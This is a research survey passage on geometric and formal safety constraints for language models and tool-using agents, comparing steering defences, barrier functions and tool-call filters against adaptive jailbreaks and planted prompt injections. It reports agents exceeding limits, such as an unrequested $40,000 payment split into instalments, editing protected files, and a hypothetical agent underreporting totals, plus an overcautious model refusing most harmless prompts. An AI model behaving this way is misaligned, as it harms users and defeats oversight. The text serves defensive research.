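Tran and colleagues later compared the Safety Polytope with their own method. They trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others, whereas Chen and colleagues had divided the attack strings between training and testing, so the same behaviour could appear in both. On unseen behaviours, the polytope reduced the rate of successful attacks on Ministral only from 51.2% to 23.9%, and didn't reduce it at all on Llama2. Changing the steering strength didn't close the gap with their method. These results suggest that the polytope fit the behaviours in its training data more than harm in general.

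### Two half-spaces per category

In a July follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) examined how many limits are needed. They replaced the concept encoder with a *sparse autoencoder*, which must also reconstruct the original activation from its few active features. This requirement prevents it from discarding everything except what separates the labelled examples.

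Their program sorts the features of unsafe texts into clusters and picks the number of clusters that separates them most cleanly. Each cluster supplies the starting direction of one limit, and further training adjusts the limits. On Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, the program chose two limits for 12 of the 14 categories and three for another. The remaining category has no result. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99% for drugs and weapons.

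Uehara and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the boundary of each category has a simple linear description. It does suggest that 20 limits per category would be more than necessary. But the score used to choose the number of clusters compares each cluster with its neighbours, so it is undefined for a single cluster and cannot select fewer than two. Whether one limit would work as well is still unknown.

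Much of the accuracy also comes from the newer model. On the older Qwen2-1.5B, two limits identified texts about child abuse with 83.3% accuracy, while five limits with random starting directions reached 93.1%. On Qwen3.5-9B, even clustering without the autoencoder gave similar accuracy, though it sometimes produced about 30 limits.

Two limits per category are consistent with the 20 to 30 that Chen and colleagues found for all harms together. Uehara and colleagues also trained one polytope for all 14 categories, with 36 limits, the sum of the numbers chosen for the separate categories. This polytope classified 94% of texts correctly, flagging 6.8% of the safe ones and missing 5.2% of the unsafe ones.

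Uehara and colleagues also tried *cones* in place of flat limits. A text is then unsafe if the direction from a cone's tip to the text's features is within some angle of the cone's learned axis. At 90 degrees a cone is a half-space, so flat limits are a special case. The safe set is everything outside all the cones, and it is not convex for angles below 90 degrees. The cones raised accuracy from 94% to 95.6%, though the researchers attribute part of the difference to a scaling problem in their polytope.

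These results all come from classifying ordinary examples from one English data set, without any adversarial test. Even in ordinary use, better classification may help little. In a moderation test with 482 prompts, Qwen2 blocked 82.4% of harmful requests without the polytope. Adding the polytope raised this to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### Barriers in representation space

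In February 2026, Tran and colleagues introduced *BarrierSteer*, which applies control barrier functions to activations. Each limit is a five-layer neural network bₖ that training makes positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. The method merges K of them into one function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κb₁(h)) + … + exp(−κb_K(h))),

which is never larger than the smallest bₖ. If B is at least 0, all the limits hold. The merged set is an inner approximation, with κ controlling how tight it is. If 14 barriers all have the value 0.02 and κ is 100, B is about −0.006, so the merged limit rejects an activation that every single one accepts.

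The method treats writing as motion through representation space. If u is the change in the activation from one token to the next, it must satisfy

∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0,

where ∇B(h) is the direction in which B rises fastest and α sets the strength of the correction. This is a single linear limit on u, so the formula for one violated limit gives the nearest permitted change directly. Correcting a token took 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2, compared with 191 for the Safety Polytope. Much of that difference is probably software overhead, since the polytope still took 140 milliseconds when it ran one gradient step instead of 100.

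The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the 80 unseen behaviours. The "adaptive" columns are for the attack that adjusts its prompts to the defended model. Tran and colleagues left this attack out of the training data.

| Model | No defence | Safety Polytope | BarrierSteer | No defence, adaptive | Safety Polytope, adaptive | BarrierSteer, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
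| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

These results are for α = 0.01. On Qwen2, raising α to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but it also made the model much less useful, like the hovercraft that may not tilt. The model refused 77% of harmless prompts, compared with 28% without a defence, and its exam score fell from 55.7 to 37.8.

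Tran and colleagues prove that each corrected change satisfies the inequality. If the activation moved smoothly, as the method assumes, it would stay in the safe set, and if it were outside the set, the violation would shrink exponentially. The proof requires the barrier to be smooth, which holds by design, and the change between two tokens to describe the motion well near the current activation. The second assumption is harder to accept because the next activation depends on which word the model picks, so the activation jumps instead of moving smoothly.

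Even under these assumptions, the guarantee is weak at the tested setting of α = 0.01. A violation may shrink by only about 1% per token, so it could take 69 tokens to halve, and a harmful answer may be complete by then. BarrierSteer did far better than this in the experiments, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

The proof also takes the learned barrier as given. If the network bₖ misclassifies a harmful text as safe, the method keeps the activation in the wrong set. Tran and colleagues state this condition and don't claim worst-case guarantees for the text.

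### A margin around the boundary

A barrier function allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the classifier matters. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, published in October, add a margin. Let c be the *clearance*, the amount by which a text's toxicity score lies below the permitted maximum, and let ε be the smallest clearance allowed. They define a penalty

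V(c) = ln(c/(c − ε)),

which goes to infinity as c falls to ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 at a clearance of 0.2 and 4.6 at 0.101. The filter requires the penalty to fall towards its value at some target clearance, at a rate proportional to the difference:

rate of change of V(c) ≤ −β(V(c) − V(target)).

With β = 2 and a target of 0.3, a text with a clearance of 0.2 must gain clearance at a rate of at least 0.115 per unit of time. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below the smaller of its starting value and the target, provided that it starts above ε and, if it starts below the target, is already growing fast enough.

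The proof concerns an idealised language model that changes continuously, does not choose words at random, and allows corrections of any size to the first token's representation. The toxicity score must be smooth, and its gradient must be nonzero throughout the region that the proof covers. The guarantee ends if the state leaves that region.

The margin can compensate for a classifier error of known size. If a smooth approximation differs from the real toxicity classifier by at most 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.06 on the real classifier. The margin can't guarantee the same protection against differences between the toxicity score and actual harm, because the size of those differences is unknown.

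Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the score never crossed the permitted maximum, but 1.3% of runs violated the margin, possibly because the simulation runs in discrete steps. The median of each run's smallest clearance rose from 0.08 with an ordinary barrier function to 0.34, but the corrections were about 56 times as large. They make no claims about deployed language models.

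### Limits that hold inside the model but not in its output

A correction at layer 20 still has to pass through the later layers and the choice of a token before it affects the text. Image generation allows a clearer test of what can go wrong between the correction and the output, because a program can check the output exactly.

*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) adds barrier conditions to models that turn random noise into a picture step by step. In one experiment, a model working directly on pixels generated pictures of a room, and a rectangle in each picture had to match a given photograph of a window to within a small tolerance. Every picture met this limit, even when the model took too few steps to draw the rest of the room well.

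They then tried Stable Diffusion v1.5, which works on a compressed version of the picture and uses a separate network, the decoder, to turn it into pixels. The method could push the finished picture towards the required pixels, but the limits no longer held exactly, because different compressed versions can decode to nearly the same picture and the decoder adds errors.

If someone knew the decoder's largest possible error, they could tighten the limits by that amount, as for the cart's inaccurate wheels. With text, it isn't clear how to measure the error, because harmfulness has no reference that a program can check against, as it can check pixels against a photograph. The attack experiments above rely on another classifier to judge the responses.

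Gadginmath and colleagues also tried to keep unwanted content out of pictures by using classifiers as barrier functions. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe pictures as clearly safe, so the barrier condition held throughout and the filter never intervened.

### A low-dimensional property or a classifier

These results may be evidence that harmfulness is low-dimensional once a model has represented a text well. Some of the best support comes from BarrierSteer, in which Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 risk categories on Qwen2. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average across all categories, so different harms seem to share some directions. Merging all 14 barriers reduced it to 0.9%, or to 2.9% when the researchers replaced the neural networks with linear limits.

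The small number of limits is weaker evidence than it looks, because any classifier that ends in a score can be written as one inequality, "score at most 0". One limit can therefore define any safe set if the encoder is flexible enough. With 30 facets, the Safety Polytope for Llama2 has about half a million coefficients, while its encoder has 67 million, so most of the description of the safe set is in the encoder. Running the encoder and checking the facets takes about 1% of the multiplications the model needs to produce a token, so neither computation nor the number of dimensions is the obstacle here.

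A sceptic would say that these polytopes are classifiers written as specifications, with a classifier's usual weaknesses. The polytope with 36 limits misses 5.2% of unsafe texts, which may be good enough for people who aren't trying to fool it. But an attacker can rephrase a request, and if each of 20 versions independently had a 5.2% chance of getting through, at least one would get through about two times in three. Adaptive attacks search for such versions systematically, and they still succeeded against BarrierSteer at least a fifth of the time on three of the four models.

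Both readings can be partly right. Ordinary harmful and harmless texts may well separate along a few directions, which makes these limits useful as fast detectors. But a separation among ordinary texts needn't hold against an attacker who looks for exceptions, so the sceptical reading seems closer to the truth for any use that needs a guarantee.

It also affects what a reviewer can check. An engineer can argue that the cart's limit of 1.5 is too high for a heavy load, but nobody can say whether a coefficient on the 9,000th feature of an encoder should be larger. People can still dispute whether a sentence in the training data deserves the label "unsafe", so for these methods the labelled examples and the labelling instructions are the closest thing to a written specification.

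## Tool calls, which mix numbers with names, text and code

A language model can also act through other software by making *tool calls*. A tool call names a program, such as one that issues refunds, and gives a value for each of the program's arguments. The surrounding software receives the call and executes it, so a filter can inspect the call before the program runs.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. Its rules concern five items of different types.

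| Item | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | number | no more than the customer paid for the order |
| Account | name | the account that paid for the order |
| Reason | text | a fault that the returns policy covers |
| Daily total | number, kept by the shop | at most $5,000, including this refund |
| Approval | yes or no | a manager must approve any refund above $200 |

### The numbers alone

The most direct approach is to treat the agent like a robot. The designer expresses every decision as a number, writes linear limits on these numbers, and puts a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter replaces an unsafe list of numbers with the nearest safe one. A separate program then tests the result against every limit, and no tool runs if the result fails. The guarantee depends only on this final test, so it holds even if the filter has a bug.

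The correction is less useful here than it is for a robot. Suppose $400 remains of today's budget and the agent proposes refunds of $150, $180 and $120. Together they exceed the budget by $50, so the nearest safe action reduces each refund by $16.67. This satisfies all the limits, but all three customers get less than the shop owes them. It would be better to pay two of them in full and ask a manager about the third.

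The approach also works only if harm shows up in the numbers. A $150 refund is the same number whether it goes to the right person or the wrong one. The numbers must also come from a reliable source. If the filter takes the daily total from the agent's own summary, an agent that underreports the total can exceed the limit.

### Yes-or-no conditions

Suppose no refund may exceed $1,000. Let x be the amount, and let y be 1 if a manager has approved the refund and 0 otherwise. The approval rule is then

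x ≤ 200 + 800y.

Since y can only be 0 or 1, the safe set is two separate segments, one for refunds up to $200 without approval and one for refunds up to $1,000 with it. The smallest convex set that contains both also includes a $600 refund with y = 0.5.

Nearest-point correction fails here even if y has to be a whole number. An unapproved refund of $500 breaks the rule. Reducing it to $200 changes the action by 300, but setting y to 1 changes it by only 1, so the filter would mark the refund as approved. The designer has to make approval part of the state, so that the filter can read it but not change it. The permitted amounts in each state then form a single interval again.

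The number of cases grows quickly when a reviewer or planning program has to consider every state. In a batch of ten refunds, each pattern of approvals has its own polytope of permitted amounts, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 polytopes. In general, k yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 2ᵏ. But the rules themselves stay short. A mixed-integer program, like the one for the ten poles, needs one approval inequality per refund, the lower limits of zero, the budget, and the requirement that each y be 0 or 1. A logical formula is easier to read: "for every refund, the amount is at most $200 or a manager has approved it."

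Testing one batch against such a formula is fast, because a program evaluates each condition once. Questions about the whole policy are harder to answer. Suppose a shop requires either a returned item or a manager's approval for every refund, doesn't take back food, and doesn't let managers approve refunds for food. Together these rules forbid every refund for food, even though each one sounds sensible.

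Deciding whether a list of such rules permits any call at all is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Deciding whether one policy implies another is co-NP-complete. A program that checks a million combinations a second can try every setting of 20 conditions in about a second, but would need more than 36,000 years for 60 conditions. Modern solvers are usually much faster because they rule out many combinations at once, but not on every policy. If the rules can also refer to any number of earlier calls and how they relate to each other, no algorithm can answer these questions in every case.

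### Names and reasons

Changing one digit of an account number may give another customer's account, so it makes no sense to replace a wrong number with the nearest permitted one. A filter can instead check whether the account is the one that paid for the order, and refuse the call if it isn't. If the refusal includes an explanation, the agent can propose something else.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a filter that works this way. Each rule specifies some tools, a condition, and the sentence of the written policy it comes from. The conditions come from a fixed list that a person programs in advance. The filter takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. It decides in about three microseconds.

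A rule can either forbid a tool while some condition holds or forbid it until some condition holds. The difference matters when a fact is missing. If nobody has looked up a customer's account, a rule that forbids refunds while the account is known to be wrong lets the refund through, but a rule that forbids refunds until the account is known to be right blocks it. NOMOS therefore prefers the second form for confirmations and authorisations. It also accepts each confirmation only once, so a customer's "yes" to one change doesn't authorise another.

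The reason for the refund is harder to check. The shop can make the agent choose from a list of reasons, and a filter can check that the choice is on the list. But the call doesn't show whether the kettle arrived broken.

One can ask another language model about properties like this. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy include narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a given document. The model's answer can only add a restriction. A wrong "yes" removes that protection, but the call must still satisfy all the exact rules about tools, recipients and amounts.

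### Arguments that are programs

Some tools accept a program as an argument. The refund agent might write a script that reads a spreadsheet of complaints and issues the refunds. The filter would then have to determine what the script will do.

No filter can determine, for every script, whether it will ever issue a refund. Suppose one could. For any program P that can't issue refunds itself, we could write a script that runs P and then refunds $500. That script issues a refund exactly if P finishes, so the filter could determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

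*Rice's theorem* extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. A faster computer doesn't help, unlike with NP-hard problems, where the difficulty is how long the computation takes.

The theorem doesn't rule out checkers that sometimes return "can't tell". A filter that blocks those cases is safe, though it also blocks some harmless scripts. Designers can also restrict what the agent may write. In their experiments, Tiffany and colleagues removed the tool that runs arbitrary Python code and required their policies to specify which terminal commands the agent may use. They note that a narrow tool for sending money, with a recipient and an amount, is much easier to constrain than one that runs any program.

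Another option is to run the program and see what it does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the operations the command requests from the operating system and translates them into 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all of these actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

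Each file has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and copies inherit it. Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, then copies a sensitive customer list into the same file and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits only the first.

If a script reads one file and then writes another, its system calls may not show whether the second file contains anything from the first. Sistla and colleagues note that exact data flow is generally undecidable. Tether treats the second file as if it does contain data from the first, which causes some false alarms.

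### Limits on sequences of calls

Three refunds of $190 to the same customer each stay below the approval threshold, but they total $570. A rule that checks each call separately can't limit the total.

The same problem came up in one of Yu and colleagues' tests. The user had only asked a question, but the agent paid $40,000 to a known payee in four instalments of $10,000. The policy permitted payments to known payees and had no rule covering their total.

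The usual remedy is to add a running total to the state. If the shop has already refunded s dollars today, the filter permits a further refund x only if

x ≤ 5,000 − s.

As with control invariance, the daily limit then holds no matter how many calls the agent makes. The totals take only one number per customer, so memory isn't a problem, but the designer has to know in advance which amounts to add up.

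Sistla and colleagues prove properties of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. For a policy with 24 rules, they proved seven properties that hold for action sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start. The proofs cover the 11 basic actions but not the translation from real commands to these actions, which they tested with randomly generated workflows.

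Other limits concern the order of calls. Tiffany and colleagues write them as *regular expressions*, a notation for patterns such as "this, then that", "either of these" and "any number of times". For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy can require the agent to list the transactions before paying anyone. It can then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list, whereas a plain list of permitted tools would allow any payment to anyone.

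A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The system turns the policy into a state diagram and tracks which states the agent could be in. If the agent may interleave two subtasks, the diagram needs a state for every pair of positions, one from each subtask. Ten independent subtasks with three states each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, although the policy needs only one short line per subtask.

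*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses logical formulas about the whole record of calls. Its refund rule for an airline requires every refund to have a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount to depend on what that lookup returned. This prevents the agent from inventing an amount, but the amount can still be wrong. Twice the ticket price, for example, also depends on the ticket price, so the policy needs a separate limit on the size of the refund.

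Rules about the past can also create dead ends. An agent may cancel a reservation and only then find that it can't issue the refund. Soteria therefore has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a diagram of steps with conditions for each branch. Dafny, a program verifier, tries to prove that every tool receives valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the booking is at most 24 hours old and cancels it. Dafny rejects it because the policy also requires checking that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights.

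Planning also helps with required follow-up steps, such as sending a receipt after every refund. A filter that only blocks calls can't make the agent send the receipt. Soteria checks that every complete path through the plan includes the required step, and checks for unfinished steps at the end of the task. Because Dafny may fail to find a proof and the agent may depart from its plan, a second program still checks each call as it happens.

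### Finished tasks, violations and false blocks

Yu et al. and He et al. both tested their systems on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. He et al. also used 43 Toolathlon tasks, which involve long sequences of work with files, documents and a terminal. In the table, the NOMOS agent is Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, and the Soteria agent is Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that newer ones have since overtaken.

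| System and tasks | Finished, no filter | Finished, with system | Finished without violations, no filter | Finished without violations, with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | 39.2% | 47.6% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | 52.4% | 50.2% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Soteria, airline | 64.0% | 88.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, retail | 53.5% | 90.4% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 18.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

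Blocking calls can help an agent finish its task, because a forbidden cancellation or booking change often ruins the result anyway. With NOMOS, the airline agent made a third as many database changes as before but finished more tasks. On Toolathlon, Soteria's agent finished fewer tasks overall but completed more tasks without breaking a rule.

Soteria had no violations in any test. However, its filter blocks every call that would break one of its formulas, and the same kind of formula defines a violation. The result therefore shows that the filter works, but not whether the formulas capture the airline's policy.

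Yu and colleagues instead counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. NOMOS reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes, and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the retail agent's. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover.

He and colleagues also measured what each part of Soteria contributes. An airline agent running GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations when it worked from an unverified plan and 10 when Dafny checked the plan. With a library of verified procedures added, it committed 12. Only the filter on individual calls brought the number to zero. Planning adds to the expense. With Claude Opus 4.6, each airline task cost about $0.80 in model fees, compared with $0.32 without Soteria.

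The rate of false blocks depends heavily on how the agent normally works. In AgentDojo, a test of whether agents follow instructions planted in the material they read, NOMOS required most targets of an action to come from the user's own request. This reduced the success rate of the planted instructions to between 0% and 3.6% in four settings, but it also blocked legitimate work in which the agent has to find the target by reading. Without planted instructions, the agent's task completion rate fell from 75% to 70% for travel tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% for tasks in a workplace chat program.

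Sapien's policies are specific to each task and blocked less legitimate work. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, agents finished one to five fewer with the policies than without them. Agents failed to recover in 11 of the 20 tasks where a policy blocked a call. Testing a call against a policy takes under a millisecond unless the policy queries a language model, but writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task.

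Tiffany and colleagues also measured how tightly the policies constrain an agent. They assumed a completely hostile agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve a given harmful goal. In AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of such goals, compared with 83% to 87% for lists of permitted tools. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, where harmful goals use the same tools as the real task, the policies ruled out 65% and the lists 32%. More than 80% of the remaining cases on each benchmark depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message, which can't be checked with exact rules.

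Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of programming and system-administration agents. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of these 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, it had opened secret files, for instance through a search that opens every file. A language-model monitor given the same policy as text stopped 89.2% of the harmful runs and 3.5% of the harmless ones.

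These figures cover only runs in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues also improved the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on new runs. They report that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone to judge content, which no formal monitor can do.

### From a written policy to a formal rule

The shop's written policy might say "be careful with suspicious claims and get approval for large refunds". Before any of these systems can enforce it, someone has to set a threshold for "large", such as more than $200, and define what makes a claim suspicious.

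*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this translation as an open research problem. Ideally, the formal rules and the written policy would agree on every decision in every state the agent can reach, but no automatic procedure can check this with certainty because ordinary language is ambiguous. The paper calls for definitions of the terms that policies leave vague, more reliable ways to compare rules with their source, and a bound on how far an automatic translation can differ from the original. But words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. Agents also combine tools in new ways as they work, so nobody can list all their possible actions in advance.

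When a language model translated the policies into rules, Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. A program can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. In a separate experiment without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never work.

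The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss pairs of rules that each block the tool the other requires first. They also don't test whether a rule has the same meaning as its source. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule against sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old records, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. A smaller error in the airline rules went undetected by the checks. The compiler turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also refused cabin upgrades, which the policy permits.

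Sometimes the written policy has more than one reasonable reading. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together. The unfiltered agent broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover them all. The reading also affects how useful the filter looks. In retail, the gain in tasks finished without violations is 6.8 percentage points on the strict reading and 0.7 on the lenient one.

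A policy written for a single task avoids some of these problems, but its author can't see the data in advance. One Sapien policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the hotel's name in the database was "London Luxury".

People can do much of the translation in a reasonable time if the domain is narrow. In a study by He and colleagues, a language model drafted the formulas and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. When they later audited their results, they still found rules that were missing or wrongly encoded. Broader policies take much longer. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies took about five years of work for SELinux, a system that restricts what programs on a Linux computer may do.

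Often there is no detailed policy to translate. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found that 85% of the agent safety and security benchmarks it reviewed have no concrete policy and rely on general goals or common sense. Where policies did exist, exact rules could enforce 74% of their requirements, often with simple, lightweight checks.
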